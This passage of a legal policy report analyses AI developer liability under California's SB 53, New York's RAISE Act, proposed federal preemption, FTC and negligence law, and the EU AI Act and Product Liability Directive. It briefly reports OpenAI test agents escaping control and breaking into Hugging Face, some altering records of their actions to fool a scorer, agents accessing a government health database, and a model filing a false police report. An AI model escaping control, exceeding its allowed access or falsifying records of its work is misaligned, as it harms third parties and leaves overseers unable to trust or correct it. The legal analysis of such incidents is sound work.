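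But Larch largely decides what it has to comply with. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, security and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Larch could write that it will consider outside testing when it sees a need. It could also drop the test from its framework a day before releasing the model and explain the change four weeks later. Larch would have to justify the change publicly, which has some value, but it would not have broken the rule about following its framework.

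SB 53 does not provide compensation for victims, but it states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. Complying with it would therefore not defeat a lawsuit by someone a model had injured.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of event people worried about when they debated SB 53, but KQED reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about it. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories.

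| Category in SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) that results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
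| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The last category does not require an injury. SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation the developer designed to elicit that deception, which is narrower than KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and some of the agents altered records of what they had done, so California could argue that they deceived their developer outside any test of deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than escape the company's controls, and that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument on the second point, though that depends on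 its other incidents.

Legislators narrowed the duty to report incidents before they passed it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Companies had a reasonable objection to a broader duty, since a developer that runs thousands of tests could flood the state with reports of minor escapes. But reports of near misses are often the most useful to a regulator, because they can help prevent an accident before it happens.

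A reporting duty would have changed little for Hugging Face. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July and would have had until 4 August to file a report, but it went public on 21 July. The duty would have mattered more for the other times OpenAI lost control of agents, most of which it had not disclosed when California sued. The public might still have learned little, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

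### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law and ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

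| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Publish and comply with it | Publish and adhere to it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
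| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. In practice, any developer that operates in both states will have to work to the shorter deadline. The choice of regulator may be a bigger difference. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make and enforce rules. It could therefore add detail to the duties without waiting for the legislature, which California's Office of Emergency Services mostly can't do.

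Both states were cautious. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding bills had failed and that those "that mirror industrial practice have become law". The companies' pledges had therefore shaped their legal duties before any court considered them.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but President Trump can't do so by himself. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). To stop SB 53, an agency still has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

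Members of Congress have proposed several statutes that would do the job:

- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) has the details).
- On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a uniform national standard in place of "a patchwork of state regulations".
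- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

There were no reports by early December that Congress had passed any of them, so SB 53 remained in force and New York's law was due to take effect in January.

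Preemption would not necessarily weaken the rules, since independent audits would go beyond anything in SB 53 and a power to block a release would go much further. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written, partly because it would preempt too much state law. The worst outcome for accountability would be a statute that overrode state laws but that federal officials lacked the money or will to enforce.

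The lawsuits over ChatGPT would probably survive a narrow preemption law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House wants to stop states from regulating AI development but would let them keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. That distinction would become very important. When a state sues a developer for misleading customers about how it tests its models, it is enforcing a general law, but the court order it seeks may regulate AI development.

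### Promises that mislead

A safety pledge is also a statement to the public, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the pledge is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has used this power for decades to enforce companies' own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private while allowing others to see it. Facebook settled by accepting an FTC order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the 2019 penalty depended on the earlier order.

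CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating AI developers for possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began in the summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. As of early December, there were no reports that the FTC had accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

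A company can break a promise without having deceived anyone. If Larch promises in January to pause when its tests show danger, and changes its mind in June, the January statement may have been an honest description of its plans. The FTC would have to show that Larch never meant the promise or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic would be hard to accuse of the latter because it announced its change. Its older policy might have been legally riskier because Anthropic had put the exception for competitors in a footnote.

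Companies might argue that a safety framework contributes to public debate and is not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Critics had accused the company of tolerating poor conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes, and it defended itself in press releases and letters to universities. The activist Marc Kasky sued, saying the statements were false. The California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales, and let the case continue. The parties later settled. A developer that describes its own testing to reassure customers is in much the same position.

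SB 53 makes it easier for the state to challenge statements about catastrophic risk, because the attorney general does not have to show that a consumer saw the statement or cared about it.

### Pledges as evidence of reasonable care

A pledge, like a developer's rules for its models, can be evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court let the plaintiffs use the police department's driving rules as this kind of evidence. If Larch had promised outside testing and skipped it, the promise would suggest that the testing was affordable.

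Companies' promises can also be used against their competitors. If most large developers say they test models for hacking ability before release, a developer that doesn't test will find it harder to call such testing impractical. But if companies all abandon their pledges, each can more easily argue that nobody else takes the precaution. After *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case, that argument would not be a complete defence, but it would help.

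Courts have considered the risk of penalizing companies for setting high standards. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle in an Indiana store, and the trial judge told the jury that Wal-Mart's employee manual reflected the company's own view of ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It said the jury could consider the manual, but a company's rules may go beyond what the law requires, and the court did not want to discourage companies from setting such rules.

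A breach of SB 53 might carry more weight than a breach of a manual. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. A victim of a large AI-enabled attack could argue that the developer broke the law by ignoring its framework. That argument would not help the Raines, whose son's death was not the sort of catastrophe SB 53 addresses.

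### OpenAI's agreement with California

A promise is easiest to enforce when a company makes it to a state in return for something. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business so that investors could hold ordinary shares in it, while its non-profit foundation kept control. Attorney General Bonta, who oversees charities in California, agreed not to oppose the plan in court after OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with his office.

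OpenAI agreed that the foundation's safety committee could require safeguards and halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had already said similar things about itself, but it can't change these terms alone, whereas Anthropic was able to rewrite its own policy. The state needs to show only that OpenAI broke the terms, not that it misled or injured anyone.

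The terms mostly cover who decides whether to release a model. California can insist that the committee has the power to stop a release but can't easily make the committee use it, so a committee that approved every model after careful discussion would comply. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face break-in a year later relied on other laws, which let him challenge the testing itself.

### Four nonprofits sue five developers

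Private groups have also tried to turn developers' public statements into legal obligations. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want a court order barring the companies from developing the most advanced models further. The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and say the companies' practices create a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the groups call unlawful include building AI that improves itself.

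The nonprofits rely mainly on statements by the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a document Anthropic filed for investors two days earlier, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs also point to recent events, such as an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police and OpenAI agents' access to an Australian government health database.

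Statements like Amodei's would make it hard for the companies to deny that a catastrophe is foreseeable. But foreseeing a danger does not make an activity unlawful, and judges will hesitate to halt an industry when Congress has chosen not to. The companies can also say that they were warning about the technology in general, including their competitors' models, and were trying to get governments to act.

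Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California voters added this requirement for private plaintiffs to the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, partly in reaction to suits like Kasky's. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits may qualify on that basis if they can show what they spent before they began preparing the lawsuit. As of early December, there were no reports that the court hearing the case had ruled on any of this.

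Florida had asked for a narrower order in September, in its existing suit against OpenAI, to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards, Claims Journal reported. This new voluntary commitment was loose because OpenAI can decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough. But if the pause had not happened, the statement could have become evidence in the state's deception case.

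### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

If companies can be punished for breaking voluntary promises, their obvious response is to make fewer or vaguer ones, and there is some evidence that this happens. Less than two months after SB 53 began to penalise large developers that ignore their own frameworks, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that it has also moved its legal obligations into a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can then keep its enforceable document modest and put its ambitions in one that it calls non-binding. Anthropic says that the goals in its new safety roadmap are not hard commitments. It had revised the policy behind them four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

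But companies began weakening their safety pledges before California had a law to enforce them, SB 53, which it enacted in September 2025. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies explicitly cited concern about competitors, which they would have even if nobody could sue them.

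SB 53's penalties are also too small to be a likely reason for Larch to drop its promise. Suppose a three-month pause would cost Larch $300 million in lost sales. The maximum penalty for breaking the promise is $1 million, a third of one per cent of that amount. If Larch drops the promise, it almost certainly wants to avoid the pause or the embarrassment of not pausing. The objection applies more strongly to negligence claims and consumer protection suits, where a specific promise could help a plaintiff win hundreds of millions of dollars.

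In shareholder lawsuits, vague statements do carry less legal risk than specific ones. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the company's chief executive resigned over violations of its ethics code. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and does not guarantee that everyone will follow it. A lawyer who reads that decision will advise a developer to write about its values rather than about how many outside experts will test its next model.

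Losing some safety pledges does little harm. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure can mislead legislators into thinking the problem is under control, and Anthropic's candour about what it could not do alone has at least strengthened the case for regulation. It would be worse if companies stopped publishing warnings and test results, which are useful even without a promise. The nonprofits' suit discourages that kind of candour. Courts can reduce the problem by treating a company's standards as evidence but not as the legal minimum, as the Indiana court did with Wal-Mart's manual.

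Legislators can go further by setting a minimum themselves, so that a company gains nothing by promising less. They would then have to decide which tests a model must pass and how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests how hard that will be, since the company could not determine from its own tests whether the risk was high or low.

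## European Union rules for developers and product makers

The European Union (EU) has set legal duties for AI developers in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. A developer that breaks it risks a large fine, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive provides that right for products marketed from 9 December 2026. Member states must implement the directive through national law, and most had not done so by late summer 2026.

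### What model developers must do

The AI Act separates a model, such as the one Larch trains, from the systems that companies build with it, such as Harbour's pharmacy app. Under Article 53, the provider (developer) of a general-purpose model must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, on request;
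- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, so that they can meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. A single death can count as a serious incident if an AI system led to it, even indirectly, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

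Neither article defines how much risk is too much. Developers have to judge that themselves, but the AI Office can question their judgement and order changes.

### App makers and deployers

Harbour would also be a provider under EU law, because it offers the app under its own name. A "deployer" in the Act is a person or organisation that uses a finished system in its work, such as a care home that asks the app about its residents' medicines. The daughter is neither a provider nor a deployer, because her use is purely personal. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the upstream developer keeps the duties for the model, while the company that builds it into a system takes on those for the system. If the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, the downstream company may have to take on both sets of duties.

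Most duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 26 requires a deployer of such a system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

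A few lighter duties cover other systems. Providers must ensure that chatbots tell users they are dealing with AI, and deployers must label deepfakes. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a shop that uses AI cameras to read its customers' emotions must put up a notice.

Under Article 25, a company also takes on a provider's duties for somebody else's system if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, a recruitment agency that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of the agency's version, but it must cooperate with the agency and supply technical information.

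The maker does not have even this duty if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In Europe, a contract term like OpenAI's ban on using answers to make important decisions about people's jobs could therefore leave the agency responsible for a system it doesn't fully understand, besides helping the company in a dispute with a customer. The developer would still have to describe the model under Article 53.

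### Fine-tuners and the one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as a developer only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

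If Larch trained its model with 3 x 10^25 operations, a company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of that, or 10^25 operations, to do so.

Developers often keep their training figures secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 x 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

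| Operations used to modify Larch's model | If Larch's figure is known | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 x 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 x 10^25 | Provider | Provider |

In the middle row, Larch's secrecy would give another company legal duties that it would otherwise have avoided.

Few companies will come near either threshold. Fine-tuning a model to answer pharmacy questions might take 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the amount needed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the duties of those who do are limited to the modification.

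The rule spares thousands of small firms from documenting a model they did not train, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company that removed the safeguards from a much larger model in this way would still use far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

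The Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, because the computing test is only indicative. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A fine-tuner that stayed below the threshold would have good reason to complain if the Commission fined it.

### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

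Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't change a developer's legal duties. The main benefit is that signatories have an accepted way to show compliance, and the Commission focuses on whether they are following the code. The Commission must also consider commitments in the code when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign must explain how its own methods satisfy the law and can expect more questions.

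The safety chapter makes the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul more like supervised plans. Developers still choose their own risk thresholds, but they must give the framework to the AI Office and may not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

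OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the AI Act's code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

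Meta has a point, since companies are less free to reject a voluntary code when the regulator uses it as a benchmark. But someone has to define "adequate" cybersecurity or testing, and without a code Meta would have to guess what the Commission would accept.

### Fines and investigations

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the enforcement of model developers' duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they also banned additional categories of AI and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

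| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material; machine-readable marking by older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models marketed before August 2025 |
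| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can demand documents from model developers, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrective measures, and order a developer to withdraw its model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

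The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reportedly all received questions about their compliance. Developers that sign the code can therefore still receive such requests.

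In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents that summer. The Commission said it was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and OpenAI mainly blamed an unreleased model for the Hugging Face break-in. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this reading. The argument for it is stronger for models that were already on sale when OpenAI tested them, because the exemption no longer covers those. OpenAI could also object that the Commission had no power to fine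 it when the break-in happened in July, though OpenAI's duties as a provider had applied for almost a year.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office now has better ways to get information. As 高 explains, members of the public can report suspected violations, people who work with a developer can do so confidentially, and businesses can complain about the developer of a model they build on. Harbour could file such a complaint if Larch refused to explain its model's limits.

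Deployers' duties depend more on national authorities, which were slow to organise. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their main contact point.

### Software as a product

The Raines and OpenAI are still arguing in California about whether ChatGPT is a product. In Europe, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software marketed under the new rules as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and names AI systems as an example. Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

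However, information is not a product, and chatbots mostly produce information. In *VI v. KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

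Two passages in the directive favour a person harmed by a wrong dose from a chatbot, though Larch could argue that the dose is no different from the newspaper's text. The newspaper printed a fixed text that a columnist had written, whereas the app produces each answer by running software, and the directive covers harm that software causes "through its execution". According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm from that behaviour. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide whether the two cases differ.

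The directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, property damage and lost data.

| Loss | Can the victim recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Hospital treatment after an overdose | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Family photographs that an AI agent destroys | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
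| A bookkeeper's client files | No, because they are professional data |
| $50,000 lost through a wrong tax deadline | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Loss of privacy through a fake nude | Not by itself |
| Hugging Face's costs after the break-in | No, because it is a company |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction between injury and financial loss when it discusses JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. Victims of financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy have to rely on other laws.

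### One claim against three companies

Suppose the father who was given too much sedative lives in Hungary, where Harbour launches its app in March 2027. Harbour buys its model from Kestrel, a Dutch company that fine-tuned Larch's model on medical texts. Larch is American. The father's losses come to €90,000.

The father can sue all three companies. Harbour is the manufacturer of the app, and Kestrel and Larch are manufacturers of its components. A component manufacturer is liable if its component was defective and made the whole product defective. Because Larch is outside the EU, he can also sue whoever imported its model into the EU or acts as its authorised representative there.

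Kestrel's fine-tuning used far too little computing power to meet the one-third threshold, so Kestrel isn't a provider of the model under the AI Act and doesn't have to give the AI Office documents about it. Kestrel can still be liable to compensate someone the model injures, because the directive treats anyone who develops a product commercially as a manufacturer.

Larch's position depends partly on how Kestrel obtained the model. If Kestrel used a fine-tuning service that Larch runs, Larch agreed to the modification, so it is hard for Larch to argue that the result is somebody else's product. Larch has a better argument if Kestrel downloaded open weights and changed them on its own computers.

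The father starts with little more than the chat log and his hospital records. If these make his claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and tell the companies to present technical material in a form he can understand. If Kestrel withholds its test results, the court must presume that its model was defective.

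The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction injured him, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act could provide such rules, but the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules for medical devices until August 2028.

His best option may be the presumption for complex cases. If he would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused his injury, he only has to show that this is likely. He doesn't need to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The companies can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the daughter had taken the dose from a different website. The presumption greatly reduces the problem of proof he would face in an American negligence case, although courts will have to decide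 what "likely" and "excessive" mean.

Each company has a possible defence:

- Harbour can point to its notice telling users to ask a pharmacist. But a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe, and Harbour could have foreseen that some people would ignore it.
- Kestrel can try to prove that the defect lay in a part of the model that its changes did not affect. That will be difficult, because fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to separate from the original training.
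- Larch can argue that the fault lay in Harbour's design, since the app never asked the patient's age.

All of them could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This "development risk" defence looks weak here because language models are well known to give wrong medical answers.

None of them can reduce what it owes by blaming the daughter. The directive lets a court reduce damages for the injured person's own fault, but not for the acts of a third party. If a defective chatbot helped to cause a shooting, its maker could not use the attacker's guilt to reduce its liability, unlike the bar in the California shooting case. But the victims would first have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to the attack.

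If all three companies are liable, the father can collect the full €90,000 from any of them. If Kestrel is bankrupt, he can collect it all from Larch. Any indemnity Larch had from Kestrel would then be worthless, and Larch would have to seek a contribution from Harbour under national law. The risk that one company can't pay falls on the other companies instead of the victim.

The father never agreed to a liability cap, but the directive would override a cap even for an injured user who had agreed to one. Contracts still affect who pays in the end. If Kestrel was a small company when it marketed the model, it could have asked Harbour to waive the right to recover money from Kestrel.

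### Free and open-source models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published a free model and Harbour built its app on it, the father could sue Harbour under the directive for a defect in the model, but not the university. This seems sensible, because Harbour earns money from the app and can decide not to use a model it hasn't tested.

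The rules are less clear for a company that gives away a model. Supplying software in exchange for a price or for most uses of personal data is commercial. But the directive is unclear on whether publishing a model free of charge to attract customers to the developer's other products also counts as commercial. Meta's Llama licence also restricts some uses, so a court might find that the model is not open-source software.

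The AI Act has its own open-source exemption, which excuses developers from some paperwork under Article 53. PPC Land reports that the licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, and that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Because the two exemptions differ, a non-profit that released a very powerful model for free would have to comply with Article 55 but might not be liable under the Product Liability Directive.

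### Countries that have changed their laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described the position with less than four months to go:

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
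| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of the countries with draft laws, and Reed Smith expected them to adopt these laws in the autumn.

A delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. If the father lived in a country that missed the deadline, its courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where possible, but they couldn't ignore clear wording to the contrary. He might be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline, but he would need to bring a second lawsuit.

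As corrected, the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026" and kept the old law only for products marketed before that date, so neither law covered products marketed on 9 December. Apps already on sale by then remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, but a substantial update can make an old app a new product. Developers update their models so often that many chatbots could come under the new rules fairly soon.

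The national laws are meant to give people the same protection across the EU, with a few exceptions. Finland, for example, will continue to exclude the development risk defence. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, but Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this. Businesses are worried about the presumptions, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on them.

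### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability does not reach. It was meant to help people who sue for negligence or other fault under national law. The proposal covered any loss for which national law allowed compensation, including financial loss and discrimination. Companies as well as individuals could claim, and deployers could also be defendants.

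It would have helped claimants by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care led to the AI system's output, if the claimant proved both the breach and that the output had caused the damage.

A woman who is refused a loan because her bank's scoring system is biased against women has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because discrimination is not a type of damage it covers. Under the AI Liability Directive, she could have asked for the system's test records. If they showed that the bank had neglected its duty to monitor the system, the court might have presumed that this neglect caused the refusal. She would still have had to prove the neglect and her loss. Without the directive, she can use national discrimination law, which already eases the burden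 of proof in some cases, or data protection law.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among legislators, and it did so later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Critics suspected American pressure because US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris that week, but the Commission denied that such pressure influenced its decision.

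Technology trade groups, including CCIA Europe, had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP) in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach" that helped only large technology companies. But BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had also criticised the proposal in 2022 because people would still have to prove somebody's fault.

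The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents revived the argument over the directive's withdrawal. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act covering the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

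Kokalari's answer doesn't meet the objection, because the AI Act punishes developers without compensating anyone. Van Sparrentak's proposal also addresses a gap in the Product Liability Directive. Manufacturers aren't liable under that directive for products they never marketed or put into service, so it may not cover a model that escapes during testing. The old AI Liability Directive would have done little to close this gap. A company such as Hugging Face could have used its presumption about causation in a European court, but OpenAI has already admitted that its models carried out the break-in, and Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

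## Bills and proposals on who should pay

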